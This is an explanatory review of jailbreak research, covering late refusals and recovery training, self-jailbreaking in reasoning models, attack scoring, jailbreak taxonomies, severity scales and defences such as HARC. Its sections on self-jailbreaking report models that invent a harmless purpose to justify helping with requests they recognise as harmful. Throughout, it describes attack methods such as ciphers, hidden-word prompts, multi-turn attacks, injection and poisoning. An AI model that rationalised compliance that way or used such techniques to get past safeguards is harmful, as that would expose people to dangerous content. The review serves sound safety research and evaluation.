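More than two thirds of the corrections came after the first quarter of the model's continuation. This suggests that the model had not merely learned to notice where the supplied text stopped, since nearly all the corrections should then have come at the very beginning. In one example, a prompt hid a request for a weapon part in unusual characters. The model trained in the ordinary way decoded the characters and kept moving towards helping, while the RECAP-trained model turned back only after working out what the request was about. As in the Haiku case, the model recognised the request before refusing it, but here it turned back before the user received an answer.

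On WildJailbreak prompts without any supplied reasoning, the RECAP-trained model reflected on its own reasoning in 74.2% of cases, against 43.9% after ordinary training.

We can't conclude from these figures that the extra reflection caused the extra safety. Ordinary training produced a safety score of at least 72.9 on the same benchmark, so many of the safe answers after ordinary training must have come without any reflection. In another test, Peng and colleagues supplied the entire chain of thought, all of it unsafe, and left the model only the final answer to write. The RECAP-trained Llama model was still safe 98.1% of the time, compared with 70.3% after ordinary training. It had no chance to correct its reasoning, so it must also have learned to write a safe answer that contradicts the reasoning before it.

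Backtracking, a 2024 method that predates RECAP, trained models to write a special reset token when an answer had gone wrong and then begin again. It used example answers and preference comparisons, and allowed a single restart. When Peng and colleagues applied it to the same Llama model, it did better than ordinary reinforcement learning on the Fortress jailbreaks (78.5 against 68.9) but worse when they supplied flawed reasoning (67.5 against 79.2). An explicit token lets software hide everything before it, but if an application shows the answer word by word, the user may already have read the bad start.

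### Learning from the model's own mistakes

RECAP's openings come from another model and stay the same throughout training. The model it trains may go wrong in different ways, and those ways change as it learns. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-ReSET*, therefore collect the flawed openings from the model itself:

1. While the model reasons about a training prompt, a separate guard model labels every token as safe or unsafe, judging all the text up to that point.
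2. Two unsafe labels in a row mark the reasoning as a failure. The software cuts it at the first unsafe token and stores what came before, including that token.
3. The model later has to continue from this stored opening and earns a reward only if its final answer is safe.
4. New failures push out the oldest ones, so the collection keeps up with the model.

The researchers trained three models on 3,000 direct requests, half of them harmful, so the jailbreaks in the tests were new to the models. A distilled Qwen model with 7 billion parameters withstood 48.1% of WildJailbreak attacks before this training, 70.5% after ordinary reinforcement learning, 74.9% after RECAP and 91.3% after Self-ReSET. On HarmBench's direct requests, the three methods scored within two points of each other. Self-ReSET's advantage therefore appears on prompts that lead the model's reasoning astray, as expected of a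 method that trains recovery.

RECAP looks weaker in this comparison than in Peng and colleagues' own. With the distilled Llama model, RECAP's WildJailbreak score was 15.9 points higher than ordinary training's in their study, but 5.2 points higher in this one. With a newer Qwen3 model, it scored slightly lower than ordinary training. The two groups trained on different prompts, and Zhang and colleagues' ordinary training already reached 87.8%, which left less room for improvement. They suggest that as models get stronger, fixed openings resemble the models' own mistakes less. This is plausible, but three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters are too few to establish it.

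Zhang and colleagues also measured a recovery rate, the share of cases in which the guard model flagged the reasoning as unsafe but the final answer was safe. Self-ReSET had a higher rate than the methods they compared it with. But they had used a guard of the same kind to select the training failures, so the measure favours recovery from mistakes that this guard can detect.

Models still struggle to recover from mistakes that are hard to see, because recovery depends on recognizing that something is wrong. In one test, the supplied reasoning was designed to prevent this by introducing the harmful aim gradually and making it seem less serious. The distilled Qwen model recovered in 23.5% of cases after Self-ReSET and 2% after RECAP, while the Llama model recovered in 37% and 10.5%, respectively.

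### Reasoning that leads away from refusal

A model can also turn from refusal to compliance partway through. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, studied open models that developers had trained further on harmless reasoning, such as mathematics, science and programming. The models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of the StrongREJECT requests before this training and to between 60% and 95% afterwards, although the requests were plainly worded and contained no jailbreak.

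In many of these cases, the model noted in its reasoning that a request was illegal, but helped after supposing that the user might be a security professional, a student or a novelist, though nothing in the request suggested this. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking. They found at least one such sentence in the reasoning behind 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model. They did not find the most common self-jailbreaking phrases in the public training data of one of the models, so that model probably did not copy the habit from there.

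The models usually gave these answers despite recognizing that the request was harmful. In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the model had correctly called the request harmful in its reasoning. When asked directly, the models classified 95% to 99% of the requests as unsafe.

To see what the excuses do, Yong and Bach examined a 7-billion-parameter model called s1.1 with two directions, one for complying and one for perceiving harm. Whenever the model wrote a self-jailbreaking sentence, they had it rewrite that sentence until the excuse was gone, leaving all the earlier text unchanged. They then compared how the two versions moved the internal state, on average over 102 cases:

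| Sentence | Change in compliance | Change in perceived harm |
|---|---|---|
| With the excuse | +3.1 | −2.9 |
| Rewritten without it | −0.2 | +0.1 |

The comparison is well controlled because everything before the sentence is identical, but it doesn't show whether the model now judges the request to be less harmful or the direction simply responds to words such as "educational". A steering test helps distinguish these explanations. Without steering, about 90% of the model's answers outlined how to do what was requested. When the researchers strengthened perceived harm immediately after the excuse, the model refused more often, and stronger steering produced more refusals.

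The excuses only partly explain the harmful answers. The s1.1 model already scored much higher on compliance than its parent model at the last token of the prompt, before it had reasoned. On every model, at least 40% of the harmful answers involved no excuse that the detector could find. The reasoning training seems to have made the models more willing to help in general, with the excuses adding to that. Yong and Bach also limited the reasoning to 500 tokens, so their rates leave out any model that would have turned back later.

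The researchers added just 50 examples of careful reasoning about safety to the 1,000 used to train s1.1. The retrained model refused more than 95% of harmful requests and kept its ability in mathematics and science. In about 37% of the cases where its answer was safe, it still made excuses for the request by supposing a harmless purpose, but refused anyway. More reasoning gives a model more chances to turn back to refusal, but whether it does so depends on what its training has rewarded.

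### Recovery from one turn to the next

A model can also return to safe behaviour in a later reply. In *Learning from Mistakes*, Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) had 48 master's students attack Minerva-7B, a language model, mostly in Italian, and analysed 597 of the conversations. They define recovery as the first safe reply after an unsafe one. Recovery is absolute if the model stays safe until the end of the conversation, and temporary if it fails again.

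The results depend on which guard model labels the replies. The smaller of two versions of Llama Guard found an unsafe reply in 202 conversations and a recovery in 87 of these (43%). The larger version found an unsafe reply in 193 and a recovery in 66 of these (34%). The smaller version found more than one recovery in 19 conversations, and the larger version did so in 5. Surprisingly, the larger version was less accurate, agreeing with human labels on 70% of conversations, compared with 77% for the smaller one.

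These are generous estimates of recovery because a safe reply counts even if the user has stopped attacking and asked something harmless. The students also tended to move on to another task once an attack had worked, so many conversations ended before the model could recover or fail again. Sorokoletova and colleagues present the study as a method and a preliminary analysis, so its numbers are tentative.

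### Does a late refusal count as safe?

How much a late refusal protects depends on what the model wrote before it and whether anyone reads that text. A reply that offers help in general and then declines the harmful part reveals nothing harmful, and 29 of the 31 late refusals that Howard and colleagues found were of this kind. A refusal that comes after the decisive step of a procedure protects very little. Yong and Bach, like Peng and colleagues, had their judges score only the final answer, so a model that works out harmful details in its reasoning and then refuses counts as safe. That is reasonable if the user never sees the reasoning, but people who run open models can read all of it.

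Researchers score such answers in very different ways. The late refusal about the poisoned tea would get these results:

| Method | Result for the late refusal |
|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | Attack failed, because the answer contains "I'm sorry" |
| Yes-or-no judge that counts partial help | Attack succeeded |
| Yes-or-no judge that requires a complete answer | Attack failed |
| Grade from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full help) | About 3, which is a success only if the threshold is 3 or lower |

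Studies differ on what counts as compliance. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) instructs its yes-or-no judge to count an answer as compliance if it includes some harmful details, or if it expresses concern but still gives the content. By contrast, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *JailMeter* that an attack succeeds only if the model answers a harmful question as completely as it would a harmless one. Yong and Bach graded answers from 1 to 5 with a threshold of 2, which would count even fairly mild ones.

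The choice of scoring method can hide real differences between models. Suppose a model responds to 100 harmful requests with 20 full answers, 30 late refusals containing "I'm sorry", and 50 immediate refusals. The attack success rate is 20% under both the phrase search and the judge that requires a complete answer, but 50% under the judge that counts partial help. If full answers are graded 5, late refusals 3 and immediate refusals 1, the average grade is 2.4.

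Now suppose further training turns all 30 late refusals into immediate ones. The rate stays at 20% under both the phrase search and the strict judge, so neither detects the improvement. Under the judge that counts partial help, the rate falls from 50% to 20%, and the average grade drops to 1.8. Only the average grade both reflects the change and treats a partial answer as less serious than a full one. Its weakness is that an average of 2.4 could equally come from many mild lapses or a few complete answers.

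Counting partial compliance can raise the measured compliance rate only modestly. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) reports that the models it tested complied fully with 17% of requests and partially with 4%, so the rate is 17% without partial compliance and 21% with it. The difference should be larger for jailbreaks that work for only a sentence or two.

Sorting answers into more than two categories helps only if researchers keep those categories separate in their analysis. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) sorts answers into full refusal, partial refusal, partial compliance and full compliance, but for its yes-or-no analysis it merges the first two into "refused" and the last two into "complied". An answer that starts to help and then refuses could be counted as either, depending on whether the judge gave more weight to the help or to the refusal.

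Tests of the methods that judge answers can leave out difficult cases. Huang and colleagues' method agreed with human labels on 97.27% of 330 answers to jailbreak prompts. Before labelling, they had removed every answer containing a phrase such as "I'm sorry", because they reasoned that most methods score these easily. Most methods do score immediate refusals easily, but the filter also removes late refusals that apologize, on which the methods disagree most.

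Kim and colleagues' refusal distance measures how long the model took to turn back, which none of these scores capture. By itself it can mislead, because it treats everything before the refusal as harmful, so a long, harmless introduction looks as bad as a paragraph of instructions. Combined with a grade for the content, it would distinguish a model that stops after a few words from one that stops after nearly finishing its answer.

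## Ways of classifying jailbreaks

An attack success rate, however carefully researchers score it, does not distinguish between kinds of jailbreak. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks and defences, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out that two attacks with similar rates can exploit quite different weaknesses and so need different defences.

Researchers classify jailbreaks in different ways depending on what they want to learn: how someone built the prompt, which failure of training it exploits, what it changes inside the model, which safeguard it gets past, or how much harm it makes possible. Competing objectives and mismatched generalization are categories of training failure. Chua and colleagues plotted harm and refusal on a plane, which gives categories of internal effect. The same prompt can be classified in all five ways, and its category in one need not determine its category in another.

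### How someone built the prompt

Most taxonomies go by construction, probably because anyone can read a prompt, while its internal effects take experiments to measure. Xu and colleagues distinguish seven types:

| Type | What the attacker relies on |
|---|---|
| Logprob-based | Output probabilities, gradients or similar signals that guide an automated search |
| Shuffle-based | Small changes to the surface of the text, such as its order or spacing |
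| LLM-based | Another language model that writes and refines the prompts |
| Multi-round | A conversation that leads up to the request by degrees |
| Flaw-based | A weakness of a particular model, such as poor handling of some languages |
| Strategy-based | Persuasion, framing or a persona that people have designed |
| Template-based | Automatic variations on ready-made prompts |

Some types in the list describe how the attacker found the prompt, and others describe the finished prompt. A persona prompt written by a language model is therefore both LLM-based and strategy-based. Xu and colleagues classify such attacks by their dominant mechanism, which leaves room for disagreement. They also exclude prefills, so their scheme omits one of the simplest ways to make a model continue a harmful answer.

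The disagreement shows up when one compares their table with that of Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *MECHAUDIT-40*, who sort 40 published attacks into eight categories of five:

- searches guided by gradients or probabilities
- searches guided by the model's answers
- rewording and persuasion
- ciphers, codes and other changes of form
- manipulation over several turns
- instructions planted in outside data
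- poisoned memory or document stores
- backdoors planted in the model's weights or training data

The last three go well beyond jailbreaks in the ordinary sense. The two tables classify some of the same attacks differently. One lists AutoDAN, an automated method, as a logprob-based attack that needs full access to the model, while the other lists it as a black-box search. Guo and colleagues group FlipAttack, which alters the order of the text, with ciphers, but Xu and colleagues put the two in separate categories.

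In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) avoid part of this problem by listing methods of finding attacks separately from the attacks. They used a language model to extract 6,366 mentions of attacks from 932 papers and merged these into 2,521 groups. One much-cited method, an automated search for strings to append to a request, appeared under 29 names, so the number of attack names is a poor guide to how many kinds of attack exist.

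A benchmark needs stricter rules than a survey, because a prompt that belongs to two categories would count twice. MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, has a taxonomy designed for this purpose. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, require that every prompt map to exactly one "leaf", the finest level of category. The taxonomy covers four broad families of single-message attack:

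- direct jailbreaks and prompts that try to override the model's policy
- changes of wording that preserve the meaning
- manipulations of encoding or formatting
- composite prompts and prompts that depend on the order of their parts

It leaves out conversations of several turns, tampering with training, attacks on infrastructure, indirect prompt injection, and attacks that rest mainly on social engineering.

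Maple and colleagues call their scheme "mechanism-first" because it classifies jailbreaks by how the prompt manipulates the model rather than by the intended harm. A mechanism in this taxonomy is a type of prompt, which an annotator can assign without looking inside any model, so the word can mislead readers of interpretability research.

The one-leaf rule makes results reproducible but loses information about combinations. For example, Chowdhury and colleagues found that a persona has more effect when a scenario accompanies it, but a single label for a roleplay prompt would not record that difference.

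### Which safeguard the prompt gets past

Dhahbi and Thimmaraju (2026), in *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses*, classify jailbreaks by the defence they target. They suppose that a chatbot checks a request and its answer in sequence, each time for forbidden wording and for harmful intent:

| | Literal wording | Intent |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 |
| Answer | Checkpoint 3 | Checkpoint 4 |

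One study designed 13 techniques, each aimed at one safety checkpoint, and ran 3,312 single-message tests on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A language model sorted the answers into four levels, and a weighted attack success rate gave partial credit for partial leaks. The weighted rate was 13% for techniques aimed at the wording of the request and between 72% and 79% for those aimed at the two checks on the answer. By model, it was 42.8% for Claude, 55.9% for GPT-5 and 59.5% for Gemini.

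These figures need careful interpretation, because the weighted success rate over all the tests was 52.7%, while the ordinary yes-or-no rate was 22.6%. If no answer counts for more than 1, at least 30% of all answers received some credit in the weighted rate but counted as failures in the yes-or-no rate. The weighted rate therefore depends heavily on how much credit a partial leak receives.

More fundamentally, Dhahbi and Thimmaraju could not see the checkpoints. They worked through the companies' ordinary interfaces and assigned each technique to a checkpoint in advance. When a technique aimed at the answer succeeded, a filter on the answer may have missed it, or there may have been no such filter and the model complied. Someone who runs a complete system could test these assignments by switching off one safeguard at a time. If the assignments are right, only the attacks assigned to that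 safeguard should succeed more often.

Iyer and colleagues face the same difficulty on a larger scale. They arrange 507 kinds of attack in a grid, with the attacker's target in the rows and the defence layer that the attack gets around in the columns:

| Column | Defence layer |
|---|---|
| Instructional | The priority of some instructions over others |
| Persuasion and deception | Safety training |
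| Obfuscation | Filters on the input |
| Cross-modal | Safeguards that cover only text |
| Indirect injection | The boundary between trusted and untrusted sources |
| Model internals | The model's architecture and internal states |

For 333 of the 507 kinds, the column, which gives the "layer bypassed", follows directly from the attack's place in the taxonomy, so it is mostly inferred from the type of prompt. Columns also accounted for most of the disagreements when a second language model reclassified 200 attacks. It chose the same row for 94.5% of them but the same cell for only 80.5%.

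Iyer and colleagues' classification of automatically found strings as obfuscation looks doubtful. They chose it because these strings get past input filters, but Arditi and colleagues found that one such string suppresses the refusal direction inside an open chat model. An operator who relied on this classification would improve the filter without fixing the weakness in the model.

The grid is more convincing as a map of what researchers have tested. Three widely used benchmarks, HarmBench, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, together cover at most 6 of the 24 cells. HarmBench tests only attempts to bypass safety training. InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover the same two cells, and both test only instructions planted in outside data. A good score against one of these kinds of attack is therefore no evidence that a model resists the other.

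### The hidden word under each scheme

The prompt that hid a dangerous word in the initials of four harmless ones is a useful test, because its internal effects are known in unusual detail. None of these works classifies it, but their definitions suggest the following labels:

| Scheme | Label for the hidden-word prompt |
|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Flaw-based, like ciphers, though a case exists for strategy-based |
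| Guo and colleagues | Change of form |
| Maple and colleagues | Encoding or formatting |
| Training failure | Mismatched generalization at first, competing objectives later in the sentence |
| Internal effect | Very little harm recognition before the answer, much more during it |
| Dhahbi and Thimmaraju | Checkpoint 1, the wording of the request |
| Iyer and colleagues | Bypass of safety by obfuscation |

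The labels based on construction largely agree, since they all describe the disguise. They omit the instruction to answer immediately without reasoning, which may have mattered as much. They also fit the beginning of the trace, before the model has decoded the word.

The conflict begins once Claude 3.5 Haiku has written the word. Nothing is disguised after that, but the model continues, apparently because it has not connected the topic with the request for instructions. This is a failure to recognize intent, which the label "Checkpoint 1" does not indicate. A developer relying on that label would improve the check on the request's wording, but based on the trace, it would be easier to check the answer, where the word is undisguised, or to train the model to reconsider the request after decoding it.

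A label for the whole prompt also cannot record the late refusal. The internal description can record it only because it consists of two measurements taken at different times.

### Does the wording predict the internal effect?

If prompts of one construction always changed a model in the same way, developers could read the internal effect off the prompt. Guo and colleagues provide the broadest test so far. They ran their 40 attacks on five open models with 3 to 20 billion parameters. For each attack and model, they paired 500 attacked runs with plain runs of the same task, which gave 100,000 pairs. At the last token of the prompt, they measured how far the attack had turned the model's state in each layer:

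distance = 1 − (a · c) / (‖a‖ ‖c‖)

Here a is the state under attack and c is the state in the plain run. If c is (3, 4) and a is (4, 3), the distance is 1 − 24/25 = 0.04. A second measure was the size of the change relative to the plain state. The values over all layers form a profile of the attack.

Guo and colleagues then trained a classifier on all but one attack and used it to predict the category of the one left out. It was right 82.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing among eight categories. The whole profile was informative, but the layer with the largest change differed from model to model and was of little use by itself.

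The way an attacker builds a prompt therefore leaves a recognizable trace, but that trace may not have anything to do with safety. A conversation of several turns, a ciphered request and an instruction inside a document are very different texts, and a model would represent them differently even without safety training. Running the same analysis on harmless messages in the same eight forms would show how much of the 82.5% comes from form alone. The profiles also do not show whether an attack worked, because the pairs include failed attempts. Guo and colleagues warn against treating an alert as proof of a successful attack.

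Ball and colleagues' jailbreak vectors are another reason for doubt, since a vector from one type of prompt worked even on types with little similarity in meaning.

The clearest counterexample comes from Haiku. Most taxonomies would group hiding the dangerous word in initials with spelling it out in separate letters, because both change the word's form. But the initials weakened Haiku's safeguard, while the separate letters triggered it. So how a jailbreak is constructed can suggest where to look inside a model, but jailbreaks in the same category can have opposite effects.

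### Does it predict which defence will work?

Guo and colleagues also built a detector that reads a model's internal states and flags those that differ from ordinary use. It caught 81.1% of the runs of attacks left out of its training, with false alarms on 0.70% of harmless runs. When they withheld a whole category of attacks from training, it still caught 78.1%. The detection rate should have fallen by far more than three points if each category needed its own defence. The detector also caught over half of the runs of each of the 40 attacks, whereas the earlier detectors in the comparison nearly failed on some of them. The attackers in these tests did not know about the detector and did not try to evade it.

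Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested defences that act while a model is running, using nine jailbreaks and two small open models. How well a defence worked depended strongly on the model, the attack and the part of the system under attack. Their taxonomy covers agents, which are models that plan, use tools and keep a memory. It sorts attacks that need no inside access by where they act: the user's message, the planning, the tools, the memory or the exchange with other agents. Sorting attacks this way is useful because a filter sometimes made the final answer safe while the agent's plan or tool use remained unsafe, which a test of the answer alone would have missed.

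The most successful category of attack also varies between models. In Guo and colleagues' tests, attacks over several turns had the highest success rate on Qwen3-4B, at 52.1%. Rewording and persuasion succeeded most often on the Llama, DeepSeek and Gemma models, and poisoned document stores did on GPT-OSS-20B. The comparison is rough because each category defines success differently, such as a harmful answer in one and a corrupted output in another. Still, a developer who used one model's ranking to plan another model's defenses could prioritize the wrong attacks.

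### Severity: the 0DIN score

None of these labels indicates how severe a jailbreak is. A cipher that gets a model to write a rude poem belongs to the same category as one that produces a working cyberattack. People who handle jailbreak reports need a separate severity scale to decide what to fix first.

0DIN, which pays researchers for reporting jailbreaks, describes a score from 0 to 10 in its *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)*. The score is ten times a weighted average of four variables, with weights of 25%, 15%, 30% and 30%, which amounts to

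score = 2.5 BV + 1.5 BM + 3 RT + 3 FD

Each variable runs from 0 to 1:

- BV, the vendor "blast radius", is the number of AI developers whose models the jailbreak affects, divided by the number tested. 0DIN caps this at 5 developers.
- BM is the same fraction for individual models, with a cap of 31.
- RT, retargetability, is the share of tested subjects on which the jailbreak works. It is 0 if the jailbreak cannot move from one subject to another.
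- FD, fidelity, is the average quality of the answers out of 100, divided by 100. Quality covers detail, correctness and plausibility.

Suppose a jailbreak works on 3 of 5 developers' models, on 5 of 10 models and on 2 of 5 subjects, and its answers average 70 out of 100. The variables are 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.7, and the score is

2.5 × 0.6 + 1.5 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.4 + 3 × 0.7 = 1.5 + 0.75 + 1.2 + 2.1 = 5.55

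Because the formula adds its parts, breadth can make up for poor answers. A jailbreak that works on everything but produces vague answers, with a fidelity of 0.2, scores 7.6. One that produces perfect answers on a single dangerous subject, but works on only one of 31 models, from one of 5 developers, scores about 3.5. 0DIN limits this problem by accepting reports only when the answers score at least 70% or 80% on a standard test, depending on the subject.

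The formula also has no term for how dangerous the subject is. The five standard tests cover two illegal drugs, a nerve agent, anthrax and the text of a famous novel, and all five count equally towards retargetability. So although the score is a reasonable measure of how widely and how well a jailbreak works, it is a poor guide to the damage the jailbreak could do.

### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

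The lack of an agreed measure of damage had serious consequences in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a restricted version of its Mythos model, which has strong hacking abilities. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that US officials heard within days that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken Fable 5. The researchers had apparently obtained information useful for cyberattacks.

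Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and withdraw the model. The Commerce Department then used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using it, and the company shut off all public access. The government had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model.

Anthropic and the administration described the jailbreak in largely different terms. Anthropic called it "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and said that it had received only "verbal evidence". The administration stressed that the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner". These descriptions could both be true, since Anthropic's concerns how many requests the jailbreak worked on and the administration's concerns who reported it. Neither establishes how much the answers would help an attacker who already had other tools, which mattered most for the decision.

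Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that Anthropic announced the model's return on 30 June, with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic also proposed a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Quartz (2026) names Amazon, Microsoft and Google among the companies working on the scale, along with other partners in Glasswing, Anthropic's cybersecurity programme. Amazon's own researchers had earlier helped to set off the dispute.

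### Anthropic's severity scale

The draft that Anthropic published covers only jailbreaks related to cybersecurity. It has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak receives points on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the answers take an attacker beyond the tools already available. The highest score, 4, is for answers at the level of an expert, or ones that greatly speed up an expert's work, with severe consequences if someone misuses them.
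- Breadth is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack on which the technique works. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to get from the technique to a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public one gets the full score, and one that took specialists months to find, or that a trusted reporter keeps secret, gets 0.

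The sum of the points determines a provisional level. Assessors may raise this level but not lower it. They might raise it, for example, if a narrow jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software or if no fix is likely soon.

If capability gain is 0, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated informational. This rule avoids the main weakness of 0DIN's formula, in which breadth can make up for useless answers. The hidden-word prompt falls outside the scale because it does not concern cybersecurity, but the same reasoning would put it at the bottom. Anyone can find the prompt in a published paper, but one sentence of general instructions almost certainly gives an attacker nothing new.

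Anthropic measures capability gain against the tools available at the time, so the same model behavior can receive different ratings at different times. Its example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw then, when by assumption no other tool could, would rate as severe, but one that finds it today rates CJS-0 because every scanner already detects it.

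This is sensible for a single report, but as rival models become more capable, the same jailbreak is rated less severe, even if attackers can do more damage with it. If several developers' models have the same weakness, each developer can point to the others' models as tools already available.

CNAS had suggested axes of its own four days before the announcement. They overlap with Anthropic's and 0DIN's only in part:

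| What the scheme measures | 0DIN | Anthropic | CNAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of models affected | Blast radius | – | – |
| Range of tasks or subjects | Retargetability | Breadth | Universality |
| Value of the answers to an attacker | Fidelity, in part | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| Effort needed to use it | – | Ease of weaponization | – |
| How easily it spreads | – | Discoverability | Diffusion |
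| Length of the task it survives | – | – | Depth |

The most notable omission from Anthropic's draft is depth, which is whether a jailbreak works for only one message or keeps working through a conversation or an agent's long task. According to CNAS, the UK's AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak of Fable 5 for single-turn conversations within hours but needed days to extend it to agents working over many turns. A scale without depth could give both versions the same score, although an agent that carries out an attack is far more dangerous than an answer that describes one.

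### Who decides the score

Critics have objected more to who applies the axes than to which axes were chosen. CNAS wants two US agencies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, to receive jailbreak reports, reproduce the attacks, test them on other developers' models and judge their severity. If the government reproduced a jailbreak itself, it would not have to choose between a company's description and a partner's reputation, as it had to in June.

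Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release. Despite these contacts, Gleave complains in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, developers dispute how severe a finding is, decide by themselves when to update their safeguards, and do not promise to act. A shared scale would give both sides the same terms for the dispute, but a developer could still give its own model a low score for capability gain. That axis takes the most judgment and is the one that can end the scoring.

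Security specialists have had a similar debate about ordinary software flaws, which they rate with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* draws lessons from two decades of experience with CVSS and related systems. Jailbreaks are harder to score because Anthropic's level can change whenever someone releases a new tool or publishes the technique, whereas the CVSS base score describes lasting properties of a flaw. A jailbreak rating therefore needs a date and may need revision.

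Anthropic called its scale an early draft and invited criticism. On 10 November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI, proposed another rating system, modelled on CVSS. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* (Ferreira, 2026), it grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely resemble three of Anthropic's four axes, which suggests that developers are converging on what to measure. Having an industry body set the criteria makes them less dependent on one company, but it does not make anyone outside the industry responsible for scoring.

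## Defences that change the model

Developers can defend against jailbreaks by changing the model itself, either retraining its weights or adjusting its internal states while it answers. Researchers have designed several of these defences to target specific weaknesses, including a model's failure to refuse requests it recognizes as harmful and its tendency to continue an answer once it has started.

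### HARC: raising both signals together

Chua and colleagues proposed HARC (Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling) in July 2026 to counter prompts that weaken the harm signal or the refusal signal. It retrains a model so that harmful text in either the prompt or the answer activates both signals.

They measure each signal as the cosine between the model's state and the relevant direction. For a harmful prompt, training minimizes the penalty

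max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

where p_harm is the harm signal at the end of the request, p_ref is the refusal signal at the last formatting token, and the margin m is 0.5. Suppose the two signals are 0.4 and −0.1. The penalty is 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7, so there is much more room to reduce it by raising the refusal signal. Once both signals reach 0.5, the penalty is zero. For a harmless prompt the penalty is max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_ref), which is zero only if neither signal is active.

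The same penalties, computed with the response-side directions, apply to the model's average state over the first 32 tokens of its answer. These response-side penalties target attacks that hide the harm until the model has started writing.

The training loss has two more terms. One trains the model to refuse harmful requests. The other preserves ordinary behaviour by penalizing the KL divergence between the original and retrained models' next-token probabilities in answers to harmless prompts, and it has ten times the weight of any other term. Training acts on two layers at first and four later. Because training also shifts the directions, the researchers recompute them every 200 steps.

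Each part of the penalty raises either the harm signal or the refusal signal, and nothing in the penalty makes one depend on the other. The evidence that HARC links them is indirect. After training, the harm and refusal directions were more closely aligned in the trained layers. The model's representations of requests rewritten by PAIR also moved to where those of plain harmful requests lie, although the training data contained no PAIR prompts.

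Chua and colleagues tested HARC on four kinds of jailbreak, and measured over-refusal with XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous:

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: harm score | Llama: harmless prompts refused | Qwen2.5-7B: harm score | Qwen: harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 0.430 | 10.9% | 0.632 | 9.1% |
| Refusal examples | 0.157 | 23.9% | 0.257 | 33.9% |
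| Preference training | 0.067 | 48.8% | 0.324 | 16.5% |
| HARC | 0.092 | 3.5% | 0.133 | 2.6% |
| HARC, then preference training | 0.015 | 10.0% | 0.260 | 5.7% |

HARC reduced the harm score about 4.7-fold on both models. A judge graded each answer from 1 to 5, and the score is the average grade minus 1, divided by 4. The paper calls this score an attack success rate, but it is not the share of requests that got a harmful answer. A score of 0.092 could mean that about 9 answers in 100 complied fully (grade 5) or that about 37 had the mildest lapse (grade 2), with the rest graded 1.

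The other drawbacks were small. On a second over-refusal test, CoCoNot, refusals rose from 7.4% to 8.1% on Llama and fell from 9.4% to 4.2% on Qwen. Average performance on five tests of general ability hardly changed, going from 0.668 to 0.670 on Llama and from 0.714 to 0.717 on Qwen.

To measure what the coupling contributes, the researchers also trained models with only the refusal examples and the KL term. On three of the attacks, these models had harm scores of 0.233 (Llama) and 0.400 (Qwen), and adding the coupling penalties lowered the scores to 0.120 and 0.173. Everything else stayed the same, so this is good evidence that the coupling helps. The KL term is the main reason over-refusal is low on Llama, where it cut refusals of harmless prompts from 23.9% to 6.5% before any coupling.

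The evidence for training on the answer as well as the prompt is weaker. Coupling at the prompt alone gave harm scores of 0.120 and 0.147, as good as or better than those of the full method. Adding coupling at the answer mainly reduced over-refusal on Qwen.

HARC's main remaining weakness is requests disguised as program code, whose score fell only from 0.350 to 0.290 on Llama and from 0.417 to 0.340 on Qwen. Chua and colleagues explain that these prompts barely activate either direction, so the training has almost nothing to amplify. The formula doesn't support this explanation, because the penalty still pushes a signal upwards when it is at zero. A simpler explanation is that the training data contained no prompts from this attack.

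HARC also worked on much larger models, cutting the harm score from 0.618 to 0.064 on Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.523 to 0.148 on Qwen2.5-72B. But on these larger models, over-refusal rose on both tests. On CoCoNot, it rose from 2.0% to 7.4% for Llama and from 2.7% to 14.8% for Qwen.

### Head Competition Steering

Deng and colleagues built a defence from the safety heads and continuation heads they had found. Head Competition Steering runs the model three times for every token: once unchanged, once with the safety heads' outputs tripled, and once with the continuation heads' outputs tripled. It then combines the scores that each run gives to the possible next tokens:

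z = z_base + α (z_safety − z_cont)

Here α sets the strength of the steering. Suppose α is 2 and the model has to choose between a word that opens a refusal and one that continues a harmful answer:

| Run | Refusing word | Complying word |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2 | 4 |
| Safety heads amplified | 3 | 3.5 |
| Continuation heads amplified | 2 | 4.5 |
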